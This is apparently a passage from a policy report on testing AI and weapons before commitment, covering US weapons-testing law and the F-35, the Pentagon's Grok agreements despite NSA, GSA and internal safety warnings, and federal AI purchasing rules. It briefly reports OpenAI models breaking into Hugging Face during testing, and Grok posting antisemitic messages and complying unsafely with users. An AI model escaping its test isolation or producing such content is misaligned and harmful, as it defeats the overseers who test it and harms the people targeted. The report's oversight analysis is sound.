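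How much research a company loses by waiting depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose a company finishes a much stronger model every 182 days and waits 75 days before using it for research. If the model makes research 30% faster than its predecessor did, the wait reduces the research done in that half-year by about 10%. If the model doubles the speed, the loss is about 21%. The loss is therefore largest for the models that speed up research most, which are also the ones most in need of testing. If only one company waited, it would fall behind its rivals by that much, which is presumably why Amodei wants a law.

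Lawmakers would also have to define "much stronger". A company could avoid the wait by bringing in a series of models, each only slightly stronger than the one before, unless the law compared each model with the last one that had gone through a wait.

The wait also applies only to research on the next model. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing them, and a company would still be testing its models during those 60 to 90 days. Preventing another such breach depends on how well the company isolates its test systems from the internet.

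## The US rule that weapons are tested before full production

The wait that Amodei proposes would need a new law, and the US military has been subject to a roughly similar one since the 1980s. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Pentagon may not build a major new weapon at full rate until it has tested the weapon in realistic conditions and Congress has received the results. Only Congress can change this rule, whereas AI companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks.

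### What the law requires

The process has five steps:

1. When the Pentagon approves a weapon's development, it also decides how many to build in "low-rate initial production", an early run that supplies weapons for testing and gets the factory going.
2. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plan in writing.
3. Typical military users try out the weapon under realistic combat conditions. The manufacturer's staff generally can't take part, and a computer simulation alone doesn't count.
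4. The Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress's defense committees must get exactly the same text as the Secretary of Defense.
5. The Pentagon decides whether to go to full-rate production.

Congress created the Director's office in 1983. Under the U.S. Code, the President appoints the Director and the Senate confirms the choice. The Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can take concerns directly to the Secretary.

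The law requires a finished test and a delivered report, but not a good result. If the Director reports that a weapon is unfit for combat, the Pentagon can still approve full production the next day, provided the committees have the report. Congress has no vote on the decision, although it controls the budget.

The Pentagon can also fund a weapon or put it into use before the full-rate decision. In that case the Director must report as soon as practicable afterwards, so the law allows for late findings.

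The law also sets no firm limit on the early production run. The U.S. Code's *Major systems* section defines low-rate production as the minimum quantity needed for testing and for building up the factory. If the quantity exceeds 10% of the planned total, the Secretary must give Congress reasons but can still go ahead. Congress legislated on these quantities in 1989 because it worried about how many weapons the Pentagon bought before testing them, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

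### The F-35

The F-35 fighter is the Pentagon's most expensive weapon program. Most of the dates below come from GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) and the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | The Pentagon chooses Lockheed Martin's design |
| 2007 | Low-rate production begins |
| 3 December 2018 | Operational testing begins |
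| September 2023 | Operational testing ends |
| February 2024 | The test office issues its classified report |
| 12 March 2024 | The Pentagon approves full-rate production |

By the time of the approval, Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 990 aircraft to the United States and its allies. The Pentagon had originally approved a low-rate run of 465.

The F-35 had 873 unresolved deficiencies when operational testing began, 13 of them in the most serious category. The test office, DOT&E, had warned that more than 600 aircraft would probably be built before testing ended, and that fixing them afterwards could be expensive. Testing took longer than expected because 64 trials needed a simulator that was years late. Once the simulator was ready, the program ran all 64 within a month, according to the test office's own account, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*.

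Breaking Defense's *Pentagon finally approves F-35 for full rate production after 5-year delay* reported that the F-35's full-rate decision came five years later than planned. GAO found that the factory had already been working at or near full rate for several years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *At Last* called the approval "in some ways moot", though it did let the Pentagon negotiate multiyear contracts.

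### How much money is committed before the report

The Pentagon can spend most of a program's money by the end of an early production run, even if that run produces a minority of the weapons. Suppose an aircraft costs $10 billion to develop, and the Pentagon plans to buy 100 at $100 million each. If it builds 30 in low-rate production, it has spent $13 billion of the program's $20 billion, or 65%, before it sees the test report.

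This also makes it harder for a bad report to stop the program. Suppose the tests show that each aircraft is worth only $120 million to the military. All 100 are then worth $12 billion, less than the program's $20 billion cost. But the remaining 70 are worth $8.4 billion and cost only $7 billion more, so it now makes sense to buy them. The same report would have been a good reason to cancel if it had been available at the start.

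For the F-35, the committed share was probably smaller. GAO has said the Pentagon had delivered more than a third of all planned aircraft before full-rate approval, but this figure seems to compare deliveries to every country with the 2,470 aircraft planned for the United States alone. In July 2024 American forces had 652 F-35s in service, about 26% of the US plan. The share was probably similar in March, because the Pentagon accepted few new aircraft between March and July.

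GAO's cost table lists $79.8 billion for development and $358.5 billion for procurement, out of a total of $442.3 billion. All of the development money plus 26% of the procurement money comes to about $175 billion, or 40% of the total. This rough estimate is too high because it includes some development money for future upgrades, but it also leaves out aircraft on order and the higher price of early aircraft, which would raise it.

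### What the F-35 report found

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained a heavily redacted copy of the test report. According to POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, the F-35 met only one of its requirements for availability, reliability and ease of maintenance. The gun could not hit its targets because of flaws in its design and installation. Every test flight of the Air Force version used an aircraft with substandard stealth features.

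The Pentagon approved full production between 12 and 40 days after the report came out. It said in its announcement, *F-35 Program Achieves Milestone C and Full-Rate Production* (2024), that it had considered the test results. The report therefore came too late for the aircraft already built but in time for the rest. Whether the Pentagon overrode the report depends on the Director's verdict on combat suitability, which is redacted in POGO's copy. The Director could have found many faults and still judged the aircraft fit for combat.

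POGO wants Congress to require a waiting period between the report and the decision, and to make the overall verdict public. It says some committee members' staff had still not seen any version of the report as of October 2024. A waiting period would give them time to object, but it would help little if the factory kept running at nearly full rate in the meantime.

### The case against one late test

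GAO argues that the Pentagon relies too heavily on testing near the end of development. For GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), published in December, its auditors read the military's testing policies, reviewed documents from eight current weapon programs and visited three test organisations, one each in the Air Force, Army and Navy. They compared what they found with four practices from GAO's earlier work on leading companies:

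- involving testers when the company first plans the product;
- testing in repeated rounds while the design is still changing;
- giving testers a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the product;
- asking users for feedback throughout.

The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices. Its policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not, and GAO found no evidence that any of the eight programs had put the practices into effect.

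GAO made 13 recommendations. In 12, it asked the Pentagon, the Air Force, the Army and the Navy to make the same three changes: let testers help plan the purchase, test repeatedly with digital twins, and build in regular feedback from users. In the other, it asked the Pentagon to write testers' involvement into its general purchasing policies. The military agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected the one on user feedback in the Navy. As of March 2026, GAO listed all 13 as open, with most of the policy changes due between the end of 2026 and January 2028.

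The F-35's engine illustrates GAO's concern. In 2008 Lockheed Martin discovered that the aircraft's cooling system needed more air from the engine than planned. In 2013 it asked for a change to the engine, but officials decided it was too late because the design and its checks were complete. GAO says the cooling problem has added $38 billion to the program's estimated lifetime cost. Lockheed Martin found the problem ten years before operational testing began, but it was already too late to change the design cheaply.

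Programs can also be left waiting for results that testers already have. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that, historically, programs usually did not receive findings until the final report was signed. Sharing them earlier would be an easy improvement that requires no new tests.

GAO has stronger evidence that the Pentagon doesn't test weapons repeatedly than that repeated testing works. The study compared policies and did not measure whether weapon programs that test repeatedly find faults sooner. Companies also rarely have to design a product that an enemy will try to defeat. And a weapon's design may change after an early test, just as an AI model may change after an early checkpoint is tested.

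Testers who help shape a design may also find it harder to judge it impartially. The law bars the Director from any responsibility for testing during development, apart from giving advice. That separation would remain if other people ran repeated early tests and an independent tester ran the final one.

### Cuts at the test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to drop work that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. The order left it with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Hegseth argued that the redundant work was delaying weapons deliveries. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programs.

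GAO also notes a November 2025 memo in which Hegseth told the Pentagon to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. GAO had drafted its study by then and did not assess the memo's effects.

Neither order changed the rule that weapons be tested before full production. On 12 November 2026, the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* section still required the Director's written approval of test plans, and a report before full production. The law still entitles the Director to "sufficient professional staff".

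With half the people, the office has to work faster, check less or take longer. Taking longer is not necessarily safe, because low-rate production can continue while the Pentagon waits for the report, as it did with the F-35. Congress may have reduced the office's workload in December 2025, when it raised the cost at which a program counts as major.

### How far the rule reaches AI

The rule covers AI that is part of a major weapon, such as targeting software in a new fighter, but usually not AI that the Pentagon buys separately.

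The U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* section now sets the thresholds at $1 billion for development or $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 prices. The previous figures were $525 million and $3.065 billion in 2020 prices, and inflation explains only part of the increase. But the thresholds don't apply to information systems, whether the Pentagon buys them as a product or a service. A subscription to a commercial chatbot would very likely count as an information system, so it would be exempt from the testing rule at any price unless the Secretary designated it a major program.

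The law also exempts rapid prototyping and rapid fielding programs, which the Pentagon intends to complete in two to five years, and software bought through special pathways. Under the U.S. Code's *Software acquisition pathways* section, these pathways can include commercial cloud services and other transaction agreements, the type of contract the Pentagon used for xAI's Grok. A program has a year from when the Pentagon first commits money to it to show that its software works. The evidence can therefore come after the commitment, though a year is much less time than the F-35's testers took.

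The Director can designate additional programs as major for the test office's purposes, which might bring a large AI purchase under the rule. But the rule would have little to block, because software has no low-rate production. Once the Pentagon has a working copy, it can give access to a hundred people or a million without building anything. A similar rule for AI would need to limit something else until the test report arrived, such as the number of users or the tasks allowed.

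A similar rule for AI would also need to cover updates. The test office reported in 2023 that the F-35 program was giving units upgrade software that was "immature, deficient, and insufficiently tested". A company can update an online AI model far more often than the Pentagon updates a fighter, so a single test before full use would soon be out of date.

The Pentagon's own testing policy covers more than the law does. According to GAO, a Pentagon instruction sets procedures for operational testing of systems and services, including those bought through non-standard routes. The instruction could cover a commercial AI service, but the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

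## Grok at the US Department of Defense

The Pentagon signed an agreement for Grok, xAI's chatbot, in July 2025 and another for classified work in February 2026. The weapons-testing law very likely doesn't cover such purchases, so it wouldn't have required a test report first. But the Pentagon had warnings about Grok's safety before the February agreement, some from its own staff.

The dates of the commitments are mostly public, but the accounts of the warnings come largely from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

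| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The National Security Agency (NSA) reviews several language models, including Grok | Unnamed people |
| 26 June 2025 | The General Services Administration (GSA) approves xAI's terms for its supply schedule | Date marked on a document |
| Early July 2025 | Grok posts antisemitic messages on X | Public posts |
| 14 July 2025 | The Pentagon announces an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million | Official release |
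| August 2025 | GSA leaves xAI out of its new AI deals, then a senior official orders Grok back onto the schedule | Unnamed sources; a leaked email |
| 25 September 2025 | GSA offers Grok to all federal agencies for 42 cents | Official release |
| December 2025 | The Pentagon agrees to add Grok to GenAI.mil, its chatbot platform | Official release |
| February 2026 | xAI signs an agreement on classified use | An unnamed defense official |
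| 31 August 2026 | Grok goes live on GenAI.mil | Official release |

### From the supply schedule to the Pentagon

GSA negotiates purchases for the whole federal government and keeps a supply schedule, a catalogue of approved vendors and agreed prices. A listing makes it easier for agencies to buy a product but doesn't oblige them to. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* describes an xAI service agreement, posted on the website of the reseller Carahsoft, that is marked as approved by GSA on 26 June 2025. In August, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, still described evaluating Grok 3 and Grok 4 as a future step. GSA therefore seems to have listed Grok before it had its own test results.

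In early July Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a code update, which had apparently added an instruction telling Grok to "not shy away" from certain claims. A test finished in June could easily have missed the problem, because it came from a later change.

xAI gave its explanation on 12 July. Two days later the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The office wanted to give the military more experience with the most advanced commercial models and to build systems in which a model carries out a series of steps. It may have chosen the four companies weeks earlier, so the announcement doesn't show that it weighed the July posts and dismissed them.

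Under President Biden, the same office had refused to pursue any use of Grok, according to unnamed people quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). They said the office found it hard to trace Grok's training data, that Grok had weak safeguards and did not follow federal standards for responsible AI, and that xAI had not tried hard enough to break into its own model. According to The Verge, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, later cited reports that xAI was a late addition that the Pentagon had not considered before March 2025.

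### What the agreement required

All four awards were other transaction agreements, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). These generally fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rules for ordinary government contracts. The Pentagon can use them for research, prototypes and, under certain conditions, production of what it has prototyped.

They appeal to companies that don't usually sell to the government. Such companies may worry about losing rights to their intellectual property, or about having to set up a special accounting system for one customer. They can also save time. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, which is a long time in AI. But GAO warns that agencies using them risk less accountability and transparency.

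This type of agreement doesn't automatically include a safety test. White House guidance from April 2025 encourages agencies to test AI before they award a contract, but doesn't require it. The guidance also says that agencies should get an authorization to operate, a formal sign-off, before using a system. An agency can follow this guidance and still test only after signing. The two sides can write tests into their agreement, but the text of xAI's does not appear to be public.

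The $200 million is the most the Pentagon may pay xAI, over two years according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025). The announcement gives no minimum. If the Pentagon ordered $5 million of work and nothing more, it would owe xAI roughly $5 million. The four companies' ceilings add up to $800 million, but that total is a poor guide to how much the government had committed in July 2025.

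The July agreement was therefore probably easy to leave. Leaving gets harder once staff and other software depend on a model, as the Pentagon found when it fell out with Anthropic. In February 2026 defense officials admitted that replacing Anthropic's Claude would be very difficult (Axios, *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). By 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, according to the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore drop a model it relies on, but in this case it needed more than six months.

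### GSA's retreat, tests and deal

GSA seems to have reacted to the antisemitic posts more strongly than the Pentagon did. In August 2025 it announced deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not with xAI. Wired reported that GSA had also been preparing a deal with xAI, and two unnamed sources told the magazine they believed GSA had dropped it because of the posts. Carahsoft also removed xAI from its list of federal products.

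The retreat didn't last long. That same month Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, wrote to staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH [White House]". Wired obtained the email, and Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* quotes it.

GSA's safety team was testing Grok around this time. The team tried to reproduce the reported problems and looked for their cause and for systematic bias, an unnamed GSA official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The agency's data office then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines. On 25 September GSA (2025) announced the 42-cent offer, which lasts 18 months for each agency that takes it up.

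The GSA result supported the September deal and apparently arrived in time for it. It is unclear whether the team had finished when Gruenbaum's email went out. If it hadn't, GSA's leaders decided to sell Grok again before they knew the result.

After the deal, GSA still kept Grok off USAi, its platform where federal employees try out different models. Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok* attributes this to continuing safety tests. By February 2026, a GSA team had sent top officials a much less favourable report. The team found that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", The Wall Street Journal reported. This means Grok too readily did what users asked when nobody had added instructions or filters to restrain it.

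That doesn't necessarily contradict the September clearance, which applied to use within guidelines. CyberScoop reported that an outside security test in July 2025 had similarly shown that Grok could act responsibly but needed strict instructions. Whether Grok was safe enough for an agency depended a good deal on how the agency set it up.

### When the NSA reviewed Grok

A classified review by the National Security Agency found that Grok had security problems that other models, including Claude, did not. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the review, dates it to November 2024. Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk's Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, a summary of press reports, also puts it in 2024. Warren (2026), in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quotes the Journal's sentence about the review without the date, so a reader could easily think the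 review was new.

November 2024 is the best-supported date for the review, though its sources are unnamed. If it is correct, the review came eight months before the Pentagon's first agreement with xAI and 15 months before its agreement on classified use. Parts of the Pentagon knew the review's conclusion at some point, because it discouraged them from using Grok.

The review can't have covered Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That release gave the Pentagon a fair argument that the finding was out of date, and therefore a reason to test the new version rather than assume it was safe. People who had reviewed Grok for the government told the Journal that, in more recent tests, it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on.

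### Warnings before the agreement on classified use

In mid-February 2026, Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, stepped down. Unnamed people told the Journal that Johnson left partly out of concern that safety had become an afterthought. In earlier memos sent up the chain of command, Johnson's team had described Grok's safety problems and asked whether it met government ethics standards. When the Journal asked for comment, Johnson pointed to a farewell post praising the team.

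The head of GSA, Ed Forst, took concerns about Grok to the White House, according to Particle.news. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then called xAI, which replied that it had a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes.

Axios reported the agreement on classified use on 23 February. The agencies gave their warnings before the agreement, according to a Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026).

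| Finding | Who had it | Commitments already made | Commitments still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA review, November 2024 | The NSA and, at some point, parts of the Pentagon | None | All |
| Objections of the Pentagon's AI office, under Biden | The office itself | None | All |
| GSA tests, summer 2025 | GSA | June listing, July Pentagon agreement | September GSA deal |
| GSA safety report, by February 2026 | Top GSA officials | Probably the September GSA deal | Classified use |
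| Memos on responsible AI, by mid-February 2026 | Officials in Johnson's chain of command | July Pentagon agreement | Classified use |

Johnson's memos are the clearest case of an overridden finding, because they had already reached senior people inside the Pentagon. It is less clear whether anyone there had seen the GSA report. Faster testing would probably not have stopped the February agreement, because the NSA's result was already more than a year old and nobody who had the memos was both willing and able to block the agreement.

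The Pentagon may have dealt with the warnings about Grok, but no public retest shows that xAI's government version fixed the problems. If it did, the case for going ahead was much better than the memos suggest.

### The case for buying Grok

Until February 2026, Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that every supplier permit "all lawful purposes", and xAI agreed. The contract terms seem to have mattered more to the Pentagon's decision than any test result.

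The Pentagon also had a reasonable argument for using more than one supplier. Michael called it a mistake to rely on any single model because the best one changes so often. Unnamed people quoted in the Journal said officials found Grok good at playing the enemy in war games, and Michael said military users found it much faster than ChatGPT or Claude. Gregory Allen, who used to work on the Pentagon's AI strategy, told the Journal in February that Grok was not yet Claude's peer.

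xAI made bolder claims for its product. On the day of the July 2025 award Katie Miller, who had joined the company from the government, called Grok the "only truth-seeking AI available to the US Government", Fortune (2025) reported. The company didn't respond when the Journal and Axios asked for comment in February 2026. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, told the Journal that the department was excited to have xAI on board, which doesn't answer the warnings.

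### Senator Warren's question

In a letter on 15 March 2026, Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had tested and evaluated Grok "as is typical in all other DoD acquisition contexts", and if so how. She also requested the classified-use agreement, a summary of the NSA and GSA concerns, and an account of what the Pentagon had done about each. She set a deadline of 30 March.

The Pentagon does not appear to have answered Warren publicly. It may have replied privately, since much of what she asked for was classified or commercially sensitive. If the Pentagon tested Grok before February, the evaluation is not available to outsiders.

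Warren's wording somewhat overstates what is typical, since the weapons-testing law probably didn't apply. But an answer of "no" would have shown that the Pentagon relied on other people's tests, which were mostly unfavourable, when it gave Grok access to secret systems.

On 29 October, seven months after Warren's deadline, the senior Democrats on two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on military AI. Their questions were similar to hers, and the subjects included contracts with AI vendors and cybersecurity safeguards (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

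### How much the government uses Grok

The military had used Grok in combat by June 2026. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn statement that it had "enabled U.S. forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions" in 96 hours during the war with Iran, according to *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026). Stanley was trying to persuade a judge not to shut down an xAI data center over pollution, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance. "Enabled" could mean anything from choosing targets to drafting reports. Even so, the statement suggests that the Pentagon would have found Grok hard to give up by then.

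Ordinary Pentagon staff had to wait longer for Grok. Hegseth said in January that it would join GenAI.mil "later this month", according to Air University, but it arrived on 31 August. The reason for the delay is unclear. By then Grok had received clearance at Impact Level 5, the top level for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That clearance covers whether a cloud system protects the data it stores. It is little evidence that Grok gives accurate answers or refuses dangerous requests, which many of the warnings were about.

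Civilian agencies made much less use of Grok. Reuters found it in only three of more than 400 documented federal uses of AI reviewed in 2025, according to The American Bazaar. Those agencies mostly used it for minor office work such as drafting documents. Many had little time to adopt Grok before the count, because the deal that cut the price of the whole subscription to less than a dollar per agency came only in September. Price can't explain the low use after that. The figure is also weak evidence about military use, because the military keeps its own list of AI projects classified.

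## AI purchases by US federal agencies

Civilian agencies mostly buy AI under ordinary federal contracts, not the looser kind of agreement the Pentagon used for Grok. They also have written rules on testing, but the firm ones apply when an agency starts using a tool, which can be months after it signs the contract.

### What agencies must do before signing and before use

The White House guidance of April 2025 is memo M-25-22 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). Under the memo, agencies "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions" when they compare vendors' offers. That is stronger than the encouragement GAO describes, but an agency short of time or experts can still decide that a test isn't practicable and sign the contract without one.

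The memo is stricter about deploying an AI system, which requires an authorization to operate. This is mainly a security check, in which an official decides whether the system protects its data well enough. An agency can therefore sign a contract in January, authorize the system in June, and owe the vendor money for the months in between.

A companion memo adds rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. An agency must test such AI and assess how it could affect people before deploying it. The agency must also monitor the AI, train the staff who use it and, where appropriate, let people appeal decisions. These duties, too, depend on use rather than purchase. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) found that agencies and vendors can struggle to work out when in a purchase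 the risk and impact assessments should happen.

M-25-22 applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that they extend after that date. It does not cover national security systems or common commercial products with some AI built in, such as word processors.

### What GAO found in 13 purchases

GAO's April 2026 review is the most detailed public account of when testing happens in these purchases. GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions in depth: four at the Pentagon, four at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), three at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at GSA. It analysed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials involved as well as officials at the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST.

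GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, using public inventories, news reports and a classified Pentagon list of more than 200 AI activities. It warns that the sample can't be generalized to other purchases. All 44 contracts are older than the M-25-22 memo, so the review can't show whether the memo has changed anything.

Officials at all five agencies told GAO they found it hard to decide how to test AI before and after awarding a contract. NIST officials said well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. Officials at several agencies added that testing a model once isn't enough, since its performance can get worse over time.

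Agencies therefore often have to design their own tests, and many lack the people to do it. Officials on a VA project that helps assess benefits claims said they struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too little technical expertise. GAO does not report how many of the 13 cases involved testing the AI before award, so its evidence on timing is limited to individual examples.

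The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for limiting damage from disasters. A new contract would have taken too long for its deadlines, so FEMA used an existing one. This restricted the terms FEMA could add, and it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award in order to improve it. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026.

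FEMA staff found that a tool for identifying damaged buildings in aerial images struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not write the problems down. GAO found that FEMA had recently kept the vendor on for another 12 months. If the officials who made that decision had not heard about the errors, the finding came too late to inform their choice, even though their colleagues already knew. FEMA later retired the tool.

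The VA hired a vendor to build a system that searches veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. In January 2023 it retired the system before putting it into production, because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the extra cost. The VA had already paid for development but avoided the cost of running the system. It kept no written record of the lessons, although it has several other AI purchases meant to prevent suicide.

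Two teams arranged their purchases so that they would have test results before making their largest commitments. The team behind USAi, GSA's platform for trying out models, told GAO that it was running a set of reliability tests on models before awarding multi-year contracts. It repeats the tests over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. It also wants to pay by usage instead of buying licences, which should commit less money in advance.

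The Pentagon first funded Maven, a program that searches images for possible military targets, without well-defined requirements, in order to get the technology quickly. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They later tried out several vendors' products under relatively small contracts before making larger purchases. They are also adding performance requirements before they award the follow-on contracts.

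Sometimes an agency gets AI without deciding to buy it. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. Vought suggests that agencies consider requiring vendors to notify them before adding new AI features, which would give agencies a chance to test the features first.

### Contract terms that hold money back

An agency that has to sign before it has test results can still limit how much it commits. Four kinds of contract term help:

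- In a trial order, the agency makes a small first purchase and decides on the rest later, as Maven did.
- With an acceptance test, it pays only once the product has passed a test described in the contract.
- With option years, it buys one year and gets the right, but not the duty, to buy more at agreed prices.
- With a termination right, it can leave early. Federal contracts usually let the government do this for its own convenience, but it pays for the work already done and some of the vendor's costs.

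Suppose an agency plans to spend $4 million a year for three years on a tool that sorts benefit claims, and a test shows that the tool flags many honest claims as fraud. The table uses invented figures to show how much the agency can still avoid spending, in millions of dollars, depending on when the result arrives.

| Contract | Result after 6 months | Result after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, no right to leave | 0 | 0 |
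| Three years, with a $1 million fee for leaving | 9 | 5 |
| One year, then two option years | 8 | 4 |
| Nine-month trial for $1 million, then one firm order for the rest | 11 | 0 |
| Payment only after an acceptance test | 12 | 12 |

If the agency has the right to leave the contract and does so after six months, it has paid $2 million and owes a $1 million fee, so it saves the other $9 million. If the contract has option years instead, the agency has committed $4 million by then. The 18-month figure assumes that it bought the second year without waiting for the evaluation result.

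The trial order saves $11 million if the test result arrives within nine months and nothing if it arrives later. An agency that uses a trial order should therefore work out how long the test will take before setting the trial's length.

Acceptance tests make more sense for checks that take days or weeks, such as running the tool on old claims whose correct outcome the agency already knows. If the test took 18 months, few vendors would wait that long for their first payment, and those that agreed would probably charge more. The agency would also have to do without the tool until the test was finished.

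The table counts only money. Replacing a tool that staff rely on can also take months, as the Pentagon found with Claude.

Under M-25-22, contracts must let the agency evaluate the AI regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year. The vendor must either provide the access and time for this or run the tests itself under close monitoring. When the agency runs the tests, it must use data it has chosen itself that resembles what the tool will process in practice. The vendor should not be able to see this data, so that it can't tune the product to the test.

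Vought encourages, but does not require, agencies to use contract terms that attach consequences to a bad result. An agency may require a vendor to meet performance standards before switching to a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. It may also tie part of the vendor's pay to performance. An agency that includes only the mandatory terms has a right to find out that the tool is failing but may have to keep paying for it.

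### AI without authorization at the Department of Agriculture

Nobody seems to have counted how often agencies buy AI before they test it. The available figures are about the next step, putting the AI into use.

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, a May 2026 report by the Department of Agriculture's (USDA) Office of Inspector General, found that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses, or 89%, had begun without first receiving an authorization to operate. Two of the other nine lacked some of the required documents. Inspectors attributed the failures to the department putting AI adoption ahead of security and governance.

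The department's regulations already required an authorization for every IT system before use, so the finding shows that a firm rule can fail almost completely. Because an authorization is a security check, the finding doesn't show that the 73 uses gave wrong answers or that nobody had tried them out first.

The inspectors also picked eight uses that they thought might be high-impact and asked how the department had classified them. The department had not carried out or documented the required reviews. Without that classification, it could not know which uses needed testing before deployment. The list of 82 may also be incomplete, since it relies on staff to report their own AI once a year.

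USDA agreed to all four of the inspectors' recommendations. Among other changes, it promised that staff would fill in a checklist for every IT purchase, confirming that they had added any AI to the inventory and judged its impact. The chief AI officer or a delegate would then approve or refuse the purchase. As USDA described it, the checklist doesn't include a test result. USDA's deadline is 30 June 2026 for the checklist and 31 December for a process to review authorizations when AI is introduced.

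### High-impact uses without finished tests

Most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, though the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. For 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, of which 445 were high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some required information on managing risks. Some of these may still have been tested, since a single blank answer about appeals would put a use in this group.

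The website AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* breaks down the answers for all 445 high-impact uses.

| Requirement | Done | In progress | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 317 |

Agencies gave no answer on testing for about 71% of the 445 uses. Many of these blanks may be legitimate, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires answers only for fully deployed uses, and agencies were still developing or trying out some of the 445.

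The figures still give a rough minimum for the share of deployed uses without finished tests or impact assessments. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the VA had 90 deployed high-impact uses in April 2026. The FBI had disclosed nine, bringing the total to at least 99. Even if all 45 finished tests were for deployed uses, at least 54 of the 99, or 55%, had no finished test on record. By the same method, at least 62, or 63%, had no finished impact assessment on record. Any other deployed uses would raise both shares.

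These shares are based on what agencies reported, and an agency may have run a test without recording it. The VA also filled in its missing answers in April, but OMB's combined file may not include them. If it doesn't, the VA's current record may be much better than these minimums suggest.

The "in progress" answers are more revealing than the blanks, because an agency that reports pre-deployment testing as in progress for a tool it has already deployed is admitting that the result will come after deployment.

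Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs of their faces, before the agency had finished its own checks. The app went into operation on 20 May 2025 with an authorization to operate, but the inventory still listed its testing and impact assessment as "in-progress", according to a copy of the entry on DHS AI Explorer. In January 2026, FedScoop reported that ICE was still working on the impact assessment. Customs and Border Protection, which owns the models behind the app, may have tested them itself.

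### The deadline of 3 April 2026

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to bring their high-impact AI uses up to standard or stop them. The Biden administration had set a deadline for similar requirements 16 months earlier, on 1 December 2024, though agencies could ask for extensions, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*.

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and checked their updated inventories.

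| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
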